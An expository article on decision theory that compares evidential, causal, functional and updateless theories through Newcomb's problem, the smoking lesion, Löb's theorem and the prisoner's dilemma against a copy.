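# Newcomb-like problems and the five-and-ten problem in updateless and acausal decision theories

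## How decision theories value an action, and what a program can prove about itself

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among its available actions. Its standard methods treat the agent as separate from the world, which responds to the agent's actions. This separation fails in a Newcomb-like problem, because some part of the world depends on a prediction, a copy or a near-copy of the agent's choice. The original case, Newcomb's problem, involves two boxes of money and a predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. In the five-and-ten problem, which has no predictor, the agent is a program that can reason about its own source code. It may prove that taking ten dollars would leave it with nothing, and so take five. Both kinds of problem have shaped the acausal decision theories, which can take into account things that are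 linked to a choice but not caused by it.

The common difficulty is that choosing means comparing what would happen under several actions, yet a deterministic agent takes only one of them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how to construct the situation in which "a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't". Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures, so he can run through the inputs in his head and pick the best. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. An action counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. Decision theories differ mainly in how they construct these statements.

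### Five rules for valuing an action

The theories share most of their arithmetic. The agent lists the possible outcomes o of an action a, multiplies the utility of each outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it) by the probability that the outcome would follow, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(a ↪ o) × u(o)

This total is the expected utility of the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did a, o would result", but the formula does not specify what that conditional means. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adapts the definition from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper and treats the main decision theories as competing interpretations of the arrow. In the table, E is expected value, V the utility of the outcome, x the agent's observations, P the agent's probabilities and G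 a graph of what depends on what. M, in the last row, gives the probability of a history h of the world if the agent's program followed the rule f.

| Theory | What the agent maximises | What it supposes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential (EDT) | E(V ∣ ACT = a, OBS = x) | it learns that it does a |
| Causal (CDT) | E(V ∣ do(ACT = a), OBS = x) | something outside the model sets its action to a |
| Policy selection (causal version) | E(V ∣ do(POLICY = π)), after which it does π(x) | it follows the rule π whatever it observes |
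| Functional (FDT) | E(V ∣ do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) | the function it computes has the output a |
| Updateless (UDT) | Σₕ M(f, h) × u(h), after which it does f(x) | its program follows the rule f |

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the first two readings with an example in which an agent can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she takes the $1, she probably has a good reason, such as a man nearby who pays $1,000 for a $1 bill. Suppose the man is there on only one day in a hundred, but was there on 90% of the days when she took the $1, and she hasn't yet checked whether he is there today. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, so it values taking the $1 bill at 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1 = $900.10 and taking the $100 bill at $100. If she follows EDT, she therefore takes the $1, but the man usually isn't there to buy it.

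The philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who knows enough about her own reasons already has the information that her action would otherwise give her. Soares and Fallenstein trace this reply to Ellery Eells. In this example, once she looks around and sees nobody, taking the $1 is no longer evidence of a buyer, and EDT recommends the $100. Soares and Fallenstein accept the reply for most cases, but not all.

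EDT has a second weakness, which matters more for programs. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A). If an agent is certain it will not do A, then P(A) = 0 and the fraction becomes 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula skips such actions, so an EDT agent certain of taking the $1 never considers the $100. A little uncertainty makes P(A) nonzero but may introduce misleading correlations. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, its processor is damaged, so the best action looks bad.

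CDT replaces conditioning with an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the most widely used formal version, the do-operator, which works on a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. For the two bills, the graph has arrows from the buyer to the agent's action (she takes the $1 when she sees him), from the buyer to her payoff, and from her action to her payoff. To evaluate do(ACT = take the $1), the agent cuts every arrow that leads into the action, sets the action, and recomputes only its effects. The buyer's presence is not one of them, so its probability stays at one in a hundred. The $1 bill is now worth 0.01 × $1,000 + 0.99 × $1 = $10.99, so she takes the $100.

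CDT is older than Pearl's graphs. Gibbard and Harper stated it in 1978 using probabilities of counterfactuals, and Lewis gave his version in 1981. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes it as a sum over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how what the agent cares about might depend on what she does. For the bills, two such hypotheses are enough, one with a buyer and one without, and weighting them by their probabilities again gives $10.99.

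All these versions assume that "the action" can be singled out as one item in the model. A sufficiently detailed description of a machine includes its transistors but has no item that is the action. Soares and Fallenstein ask how CDT would handle an agent that may overheat when it thinks too long, if the model leaves out the transistors that heat up. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that model a world containing themselves, describes CDT as useful only where the modelled system does not contain the agent.

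*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that in such a world, an agent that treats its choice as an intervention ignores what its choices reveal about similar agents. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds that the field still lacks a unified modelling language and proposes structural equations, a standard tool of causal statistics, as one.

FDT also performs surgery on a graph, but it intervenes on the output of the function that the agent computes. This matters if a second machine in a distant town runs the agent's program on the same input, and a bank pays the agent $500 if that machine outputs "take the $1". A CDT agent holds fixed the probability q that the distant machine outputs "take the $1". Taking the $1 is then worth $10.99 + $500q and taking the $100 is worth $100 + $500q, so the second machine does not affect its choice. An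 FDT agent treats both machines as returning the same output, so the total is $510.99 if the function outputs "take the $1" and $100 if it outputs "take the $100". The FDT agent therefore takes the $1. Without the second machine, it would agree with CDT, because the buyer does not compute the agent's function.

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's display. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because changing the colour of one would not change the other. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT but describes FDT fairly. In its description, the agent chooses what her decision function should output, remembering that the same function may be in use "elsewhere and elsewhen".

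This move requires supposing something logically impossible, because a function that outputs "take the $100" on a given input does so as a matter of mathematics. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares considered asking "what if I used a different function?" instead, but the distant machine would still run the actual program, so keeping the two consistent would again require imagining that program with a different output. They would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the world as it would be if the sentence were true, but they concede that nobody knows how to define one. Their formula therefore takes the graph G, with its logical arrows already drawn, as an input. They describe discovering those arrows from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Until someone solves it, FDT gives definite advice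 only where people already agree on what depends on what.

### Policies, and where the updateless theory came from

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. EDT and CDT first update on the observation and then rank the available actions. Policy selection ranks policies using the agent's beliefs from before the observation, then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what was observed. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this loses nothing, because one available policy is to act exactly as an updating agent would, while an updating agent cannot always imitate the best policy. Policy selection does require more computation, since two actions and ten possible observations already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. David Gauthier recommended choosing by policy in 1994, and Christopher Meacham proposed a similar procedure in 2010.

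Wei Dai combined policy selection with the supposition about a program's output in steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky was discussing an unpublished "timeless decision theory" on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning. In that theory, the agent supposes that its own computation has a given output, but it still picks an action separately for each state of knowledge. Dai (2009) doubted that the theory would appear soon, so in *Towards a New Decision Theory* he assembled an alternative from the forum's ideas and his own. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he posted it on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the word "updateless". Yudkowsky published a long account of his theory in 2010. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn independently arrived at the idea of intervening on the decision rather than the act, in work published in 2012.

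Dai's agent is a program S that takes a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. The world is another program, or a list of candidate programs, that calls S. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S on X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that never call S but call a different program with the same outputs. Since S cannot be certain of all these consequences, Dai gave it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns them probabilities, but did not specify how the subroutine works.

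McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the formulas. In the first version, UDT1, the agent with input X chooses the output Y that maximises

EU(Y) = Σₕ M(X, Y, h) × u(h)

where M is the mathematical intuition and h runs over the possible histories of the world programs. The agent never deletes the worlds that its observation rules out. It can ignore a program that never calls it on X and does not otherwise depend on its output, but it does not rescale the probabilities of the rest. Ordinary learning survives this. Dai's example is an urn of five red and five white balls, where S must forecast the colour of each ball drawn. The outputs with the best average score are the usual updated probabilities, the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left.

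UDT1 still chooses one output at a time, which can go wrong when the right output depends on what the program does elsewhere. Suppose two rooms, numbered 1 and 2, each hold a copy of the program. Each copy sees its room number and answers A or B, and each earns $10 if the answers differ. In room 1 neither answer looks better, so the program breaks the tie alphabetically and answers A. The copy in room 2 does the same, and both earn nothing. In February 2010 Dai's *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* introduced a revised version, UDT1.1, which ranks the four possible rules from room numbers to answers. Under two of them, each copy earns $10. Both copies rank the rules and break the tie identically, so they choose the same rule, such as A in room 1 and B in room 2. The short definition on LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page follows the revision in saying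 that the best agent is the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by its prior beliefs.

FDT and UDT are therefore closely related. Like UDT1, the published FDT formula uses the observation only to determine which output the agent intervenes on, and does not condition on it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that ranks policies, which is close to UDT1.1. The remaining difference is in how the theories model the world. FDT needs a graph with logical arrows, while UDT needs a list of programs and a mathematical intuition about how they run.

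### Agents and universes as programs

Neither FDT, with its missing arrows, nor UDT, with its unexplained M, gives a method for working out what follows from supposing that a program returns a given output. An obvious candidate is to derive the consequences by proof in formal logic.

In this setting the agent is a program A() that returns an action. The universe is a program U() that runs A() and returns the agent's payoff. The empty brackets mean that neither program needs an input. For the two bills, without the buyer or the second machine, U() returns 100 if A() returns "hundred" and 1 if A() returns "one". The agent can look for proofs of sentences such as "if A() = one, then U() = 1" and compare the payoffs.

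For this, A() must contain a description of U(), which contains A(). This circularity is harmless because a program can store a text with a gap in it and rebuild its own full source code by filling the gap with a quotation of that same text. Programmers call this quining, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that it works in general. Two programs can refer to each other's source code in the same way.

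The proofs are usually written in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Numbers can encode programs and step-by-step records of their runs, so PA can express "A() returns hundred" as a statement about numbers. Numbers can also encode proofs, which are finite strings of symbols, so PA can express "there is a proof of P in PA". Logicians abbreviate that statement as □P, and "provable" here means provable in PA.

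Such a theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can prove false sentences.

The "if" in these proofs is weaker than the "if" of ordinary speech. In logic, "if P, then Q" (written P → Q) is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P is false, and a theory that proves "not P" also proves P → Q for every Q. Suppose A() returns "hundred". PA can prove that A() does not return "one", because the run is finite and each step can be checked. It then proves "if A() = one, then U() = 1", which sounds right, but also "if A() = one, then U() = 1,000,000". The second is a spurious counterfactual, a conditional about an action that is true or provable only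 because the agent does not take it.

People do not reason this way about impossible suppositions. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even after a proof that P ≠ NP, most people would still accept that if P = NP, much of the internet's cryptography would fail. Logical implication cannot separate this from the claim that if P = NP, cryptography would be fine, because both are true when P = NP is false. An agent that searches for proofs might still escape this problem, because it has to finish its search before it acts and may never find a proof of what it will do. Whether it escapes depends on what PA can prove about its own proofs.

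### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability: is it provable? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the question deceptively simple. Martin Löb answered it in 1955 (the sentence is provable) with a more general theorem. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

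The Open Logic Project, an open textbook, states that a theory like PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P. PA therefore proves almost none of the interesting statements of this form, even though anyone who trusts PA accepts all of them. For example, if PA proved "if 1 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5.

The proof resembles a joke about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", but replaces truth with provability. It uses three facts about PA. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. PA proves that if an implication and its "if" part are both provable, then so is its "then" part. And PA proves that if a sentence is provable, then the fact that it is provable is also provable. The proof assumes that PA proves □P → P.

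1. By the same kind of self-reference as in quining, there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", that is, □L → P.
2. Inside PA, suppose □L. Then □L → P is provable as well, by step 1 and the second fact.
3. By the third fact, □L is itself provable. Together with step 2 this makes P provable, so PA has established □L → □P.
4. The assumption □P → P turns this into □L → P.
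5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA has proved L. By the first fact it also proves □L, and step 4 then yields P.

By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* shows that this is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is "0 = 1". PA proves that 0 = 1 is false, so inside PA "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which states that PA is consistent. If PA proved that statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

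Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but not sound: PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, but the axiom is false.

Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for researchers on self-referential agents. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that he considers the theorem important because it shows, in a basic form, the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as one of the facts about the world. The theorem limits what such an algorithm can prove, but also gives it a way to prove things. To prove P, it is enough to prove that if P is provable, then P is true. For most sentences, that is no easier than proving P directly. But a program that acts on the proofs it finds can make a sentence about its own action true by finding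 a proof of it, and the five-and-ten problem arises from this possibility.

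## Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist, devised the problem, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, was the first to discuss it in print. He imagines a being that has often predicted people's choices correctly and has never, as far as the participant knows, been wrong about hers. She faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already forecast her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. She knows all of this but cannot see into the opaque box. (If she could, the problem would be a different one.)

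| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick found that people divided almost evenly, with many on each side thinking that "the opposing half is just being silly". Philosophers still disagree. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% chose two boxes, 21% chose one and 47% gave some other answer. In the 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

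### Expected utility against dominance

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. EDT's values for the two actions are:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is worth more when 2p × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. At p = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The opaque box is full with probability p if she takes one box and 1 − p if she takes both, a gap of 2p − 1. Equivalently, then, under EDT she takes only the opaque box when this gap exceeds $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001.

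EDT therefore recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certainly right, and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. At that accuracy, however, EDT still recommends one-boxing, which it values at $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both boxes.

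CDT evaluates both actions using the same value of q, the participant's probability that the opaque box is full, because her choice cannot affect what the predictor did earlier. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. If q is 0.01, these values are $10,000 and $11,000. A participant who notices that she is about to take both boxes may lower q almost to zero, but taking both is $1,000 better at every value of q.

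Two-boxing pays more in each column of the table, so it is the dominant action. But dominance arguments are not always sound. A student might reason that whether she passes or fails, she would rather not have studied, so she should not study. This argument fails because studying affects whether she passes. Defenders of CDT say that dominance arguments are sound as long as the action has no causal influence on the column. Defenders of EDT also require that the action provide no evidence about the column, and in Newcomb's problem it provides strong evidence.

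### Two routes to one-boxing

FDT and UDT also take one box, but without relying on the choice as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behaviour. The model and the agent then compute the same function, like the two calculators. In FDT's graph, one node represents that function's output, with arrows to the forecast and the agent's action. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* describes the same structure for timeless decision theory. Setting the node to "one box" also sets the forecast, so with a perfect model the agent compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both. If the predictor garbles the model's answer with probability 1 − p, FDT's expected-value calculations are the same as EDT's.

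In Dai's version of the updateless theory, the world program calls the agent's program S twice on the same input, once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. If S returns "one box", the history ends with $1,000,000, and if it returns "both", it ends with $1,000. The participant observes nothing that depends on the forecast, so ranking whole policies gives the same answer as ranking single outputs. (Whether an agent can establish these payoffs by formal proof is a harder question.)

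EDT and FDT can recommend different choices when the forecast matches the choice for some reason other than the predictor running the agent's function. Suppose the predictor runs that function in a fraction r of cases and otherwise bases its forecast on her education. For FDT, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by r and costs $1,000, so FDT one-boxes when r exceeds 0.001. EDT also takes into account what her choice reveals about how people with her education tend to choose. If r is zero, EDT may still take one box, while FDT, on this reading, takes both.

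The smoking lesion is the standard case in which nothing else computes the agent's decision function. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Suppose the pleasure is worth $1,000 and cancer −$1,000,000, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers develop cancer. Under a simple application of EDT, smoking has an expected value of −$899,000 and abstaining −$100,000, so she should abstain. The difference of $799,000 is the same as in Newcomb's problem at p = 0.9.

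CDT recommends that Susan smoke, because it keeps her probability of having the lesion fixed. FDT also recommends smoking, because changing the output of her decision function would not change the lesion. So does UDT, provided that its mathematical intuition treats the lesion as independent of the program's output. FDT and UDT therefore recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without recommending that Susan abstain from smoking. This is an advantage, because almost everyone who has written about the case, including the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, thinks that she should smoke.

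### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT give the same reply here as in the case of the $1 bill. If the lesion works by making Susan want to smoke, she can feel that desire, the "tickle", before she chooses, and her choice then carries no further news:

P(lesion ∣ tickle, smokes) = P(lesion ∣ tickle, abstains)

Under EDT, she should then smoke. Ahmed accepts this, but observes that if she can sense the tickle, her case no longer tests EDT against CDT. For the case to test them, the lesion must act through something she cannot observe in advance.

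Radford Neal constructs a version of the smoking lesion problem in *When to take one box, when to take two*. Everyone in his story wants to smoke and knows that smoking does not cause cancer. The lesion makes people more likely to reason with a rule such as CDT. Susan, who is deciding whether to smoke, therefore cannot infer from her desire to smoke whether she has the lesion, and only her decision reveals which kind of reasoner she is.

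Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd because a realistic one would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of it. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion would have to work through their desires. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone has heard of the lesion. Ellery Eells objected that rational people all use the correct decision rule, so no lesion could influence which rule they use. Neal replies that people can think carefully about Newcomb's problem for decades and still be mistaken. That seems right, since at least one side of the dispute must be mistaken.

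The exchange matters because Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Neal's story. Everyone wants more money and knows the rules, so people who choose differently must be reasoning differently. The tickle defence would make EDT take both boxes only if the participant could detect, before choosing, what the predictor had relied on.

### The causal case and the answers to it

Nozick strengthens the dominance argument by imagining a friend who sits on the far side of the boxes and can see into the opaque one. The friend may not speak, but the participant knows the friend would want her to take both boxes, whether the opaque one is full or empty.

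In a related argument, the philosopher John Pollock supposes that the predictor bases its prediction on a gene, one variant of which is common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. A participant who took a genetic test would learn what was in the opaque box and would then take both boxes. Since she would do so whatever the result, Pollock concludes that she should also take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the two problems differ, because her choice is evidence of what the box contains only if she has not taken the test. Anyone who treats this difference as irrelevant is assuming that only causal effects count, which is the point in dispute.

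Ahmed's reply is consistent but has an odd consequence. Suppose the two variants are equally common, and taking the test is no evidence of having either. An EDT agent who takes the test will then take both boxes and get $501,000 on average. Without the test she takes one box and, at p = 0.9, gets $900,000 on average. She should therefore refuse the test even if it is free.

Critics of two-boxing ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" At p = 0.9, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, and two-boxers can foresee this. David Lewis, defending causal decision theory, replied that two-boxers never had a chance at the million because their opaque boxes were already empty. On his view, one-boxers choose irrationally but end up richer because the predictor rewards people it expects to choose that way, so their opaque boxes usually contain the million.

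In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis also asked whether causal theorists could make the same objection to EDT, using a predictor that rewards choices that are irrational by EDT's standards, and concluded that they could not. If the predictor convincingly announces a reward for some choice, making that choice becomes good news, so EDT recommends it. Such a predictor therefore cannot make EDT agents poor in the way that Newcomb's predictor makes CDT agents poor. Lewis still did not think that comparing the agents' riches settled which theory is right.

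Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops the causal reply as a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Gallow says that in an earlier version, Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. She eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, rather than the wealth they have. Two-boxers do better by that standard, since each collects $1,000 that one-boxing would have left behind.

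One-boxers reply that the predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, so saying that it rewards irrationality presupposes that one-boxing is irrational. They also dispute the argument that one-boxers and two-boxers simply face different opportunities. Under FDT, a participant's opportunity depends on the output of her own decision function, so she cannot treat an empty box as mere bad luck.

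Before a near-perfect predictor examines her, a CDT agent would pay almost $999,000 to turn herself into a one-boxer if she could. Defenders of CDT accept this, arguing that it can be rational to acquire an irrational disposition that someone rewards, but that acting on it later is still irrational. Simon Burgess argues that people should commit themselves to one box while they can still influence the prediction, but that those who reach the boxes uncommitted should take both. A UDT agent does not treat the two stages differently, because when she acts she follows the policy that looked best beforehand.

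In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales defends Lewis's view that the argument from riches does not resolve the debate. Both sides can explain why one-boxers are richer. They disagree about whether a participant should regard the contents of the box as depending on her choice, and that is hard to judge without knowing how the predictor works.

### How a predictor could gain its accuracy

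Neal describes a predictor that needs no unusual powers. It sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, and predicts each person's choice from how often members of their category take one box. Groups of people differ on average in nearly every habit, so they very probably differ in this choice too.

In one of his examples, 5% of people one-box in a category that makes up 80% of the population, and 55% one-box in the category that makes up the other 20%. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalise these figures by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, and the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for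 one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

To collect the frequencies, the predictor would have to deceive a sample of people into believing that they faced a real predictor of a stated accuracy, and then record their choices. If those choices did not allow that accuracy, it would try a lower figure on new people until the stated accuracy matched the accuracy it achieved.

A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suggests that such a scheme could work. They told 40 participants that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice. No such program existed, but 65% took one box. A simple rule applied afterwards to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal cautions that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because the experimenters chose the rule using the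 same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

A good record does not by itself give the participant a Newcomb problem. She must also believe that the accuracy applies to her, given everything else she knows about herself. Neal calculates what she should believe under several assumptions:

- If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice tells her nothing more about the box, and EDT recommends taking both.
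- If she does not know her category and has no other relevant information, she should believe that the forecast is correct with exactly the predictor's accuracy.
- If she knows her category but not how its members choose, the answer depends on the sizes of the categories and on her expectations. With an accuracy of 0.7, two equal categories and no expectations about either, her probability is 0.7. If the categories hold 80% and 20% of people, it is 0.717 in the larger and 0.631 in the smaller.

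Strong expectations can move these figures much further. In Neal's most extreme example, a participant in the smaller category should assign probability 0.769 to the forecast being right if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. Her probability that the opaque box is full is therefore 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both. The gap of 0.056 is well above 0.001, so EDT still recommends taking one box. EDT and CDT therefore conflict even with considerable imprecision about the predictor.

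Neal thinks that the participant should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories. Besides the smoking lesion, he relies on what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population would one-box, and none otherwise. Participants know, for instance, that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who starts at even odds and considers herself typical should reason that, if she takes one box, the probability that the boxes are full is

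(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. But either everyone's opaque box is full or everyone's is empty, so the two-boxers in any population leave with exactly $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument now seems to count against one-boxing.

A defender of EDT can reply by comparing people across populations. If the two kinds of population are equally common and equally large, 80% of all one-boxers live in the rich ones, and one-boxers average $800,000 while two-boxers average $201,000. Still, the example shows that the argument from riches depends on whom one compares, and a participant cannot move to another population by taking one box.

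Predicting from categories is also a problem for FDT, because a predictor that looks up someone's education does not run her decision function. Neal points out that if FDT therefore takes both boxes, its followers will be as poor as CDT's, and FDT loses one of the main arguments in its favour. An FDT agent might instead suppose that past participants, whose choices supplied the frequencies, used the same decision function as she does, but Neal finds this extravagant. FDT does not settle which view is right, because it takes the graph of logical dependence as given.

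Near-perfect accuracy is another matter. Neal argues that it would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. The participant must then give even odds to being the simulation, whose choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If she cares about what the real person receives, CDT's advantage for one-boxing is

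½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

and CDT takes one box. If the simulated participant cared nothing for the real one, CDT would still take both.

On this account, CDT gives the intuitive answer for both kinds of predictor, and FDT is unnecessary. The account assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness and that no predictors fall between the two kinds. Neal concedes that it is hard to say whether a model could be too accurate to count as a category and still not be conscious. He also notes that a predictor could exactly copy an artificial intelligence running on a digital computer, but he sets that case aside because the standard problem concerns humans.

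### Scoring the theories by what they earn

Sjölander thinks the dispute has lasted partly because people call one theory better than another without saying by what measure. He describes the situation with structural equations, each of which sets a variable as a function of its causes and a random error term. An agent is one set of values for all the error terms. He adds variables for the agent's decision theory and her subjective model of the world.

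He measures a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility a population would receive if someone made everyone in it follow d. He has in mind a policy-maker who could promote a way of deciding through education or regulation.

Sjölander defines EDT and CDT by averages over the population. He adds a "personal decision theory" (PDT), under which each agent takes the action that she expects would give herself the most utility. Suppose smoking would be good for 70% of people and bad for the other 30%, and utility is 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse. Under CDT everyone smokes and average utility is 0.7, while under PDT each person does what suits her and the average is 1.

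He proves that PDT scores at least as well as every other theory, and CDT at least as well as EDT. The proof assumes that agents have correct models of whatever their theory requires them to estimate, and that a theory affects utility only through the action it recommends. The first assumption is very demanding for PDT, since each agent must know exactly how every action would turn out for her. Many causal theorists would also say that CDT already requires an agent to use what she knows about herself, so PDT may differ less from CDT than his definitions suggest.

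Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may detect signs of the agent's decision theory, for instance in her eye movements or neural activity. The theory then affects her payoff through the forecast as well as her action. CDT and PDT both take two boxes, and EDT takes one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Following CDT gains $1,000 and loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so Sjölander concludes that CDT and PDT do better than EDT when Δ is below 0.001 and worse when it is above.

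This verdict still assumes that the models are correct. It also assumes that theories recommending the same action to everyone lead to the same chance of each forecast. Under these assumptions, it extends to every theory that gives everyone the same definite advice, so a theory such as FDT would score the same as EDT whenever it recommends taking one box. A theory that randomises could do better than either for some predictors.

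The threshold of 0.001 is the same as in EDT's calculation, but here it applies to Δ, which measures how far the forecast would change if people decided differently. EDT's calculation uses the difference in how often the box is full between people who take one box and people who take both. If the predictor sees only age, sex and education, that difference may be large while Δ is zero, and an EDT agent then takes one box and gets less money than it would by taking both.

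A defender of CDT need not accept the measure as a test of rational choice, because it changes the agent's theory before the predictor makes its forecast, and CDT's defenders already agree that being a one-boxer at that stage can be profitable. Sjölander's policy-maker also has to decide when to act. If people change how they decide after Neal's category-based predictor has collected its frequencies, the forecasts stay the same and CDT scores higher. If they change beforehand, the frequencies reflect their new choices, Δ comes close to 1, and EDT scores higher.

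## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Disputes about Newcomb's problem are often about how the predictor works. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy replaces the predictor with a second instance of the agent's own program. Two identical deterministic programs must each choose, once and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other is identical, and each cares only about its own payoff. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the program that chooses the row.

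| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Program defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

CDT treats the probability p that the copy cooperates as fixed, because neither program's action causes the other's. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of p, so both programs defect and each receives 1. Standard game theory gives the same result, because mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice.

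The acausal theories start from the fact that two identical deterministic programs cannot act differently, so each gets 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of the function that both programs compute. In UDT, the world program calls the agent's program twice on the same input. All three agents cooperate because 2 is better than 1.

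David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two puzzles are versions of one problem. Defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other player does, just as taking the transparent box adds $1,000. The other player's cooperation adds 2, just as a full opaque box adds $1,000,000. Each player's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Lewis defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and he defended defection for the same reason.

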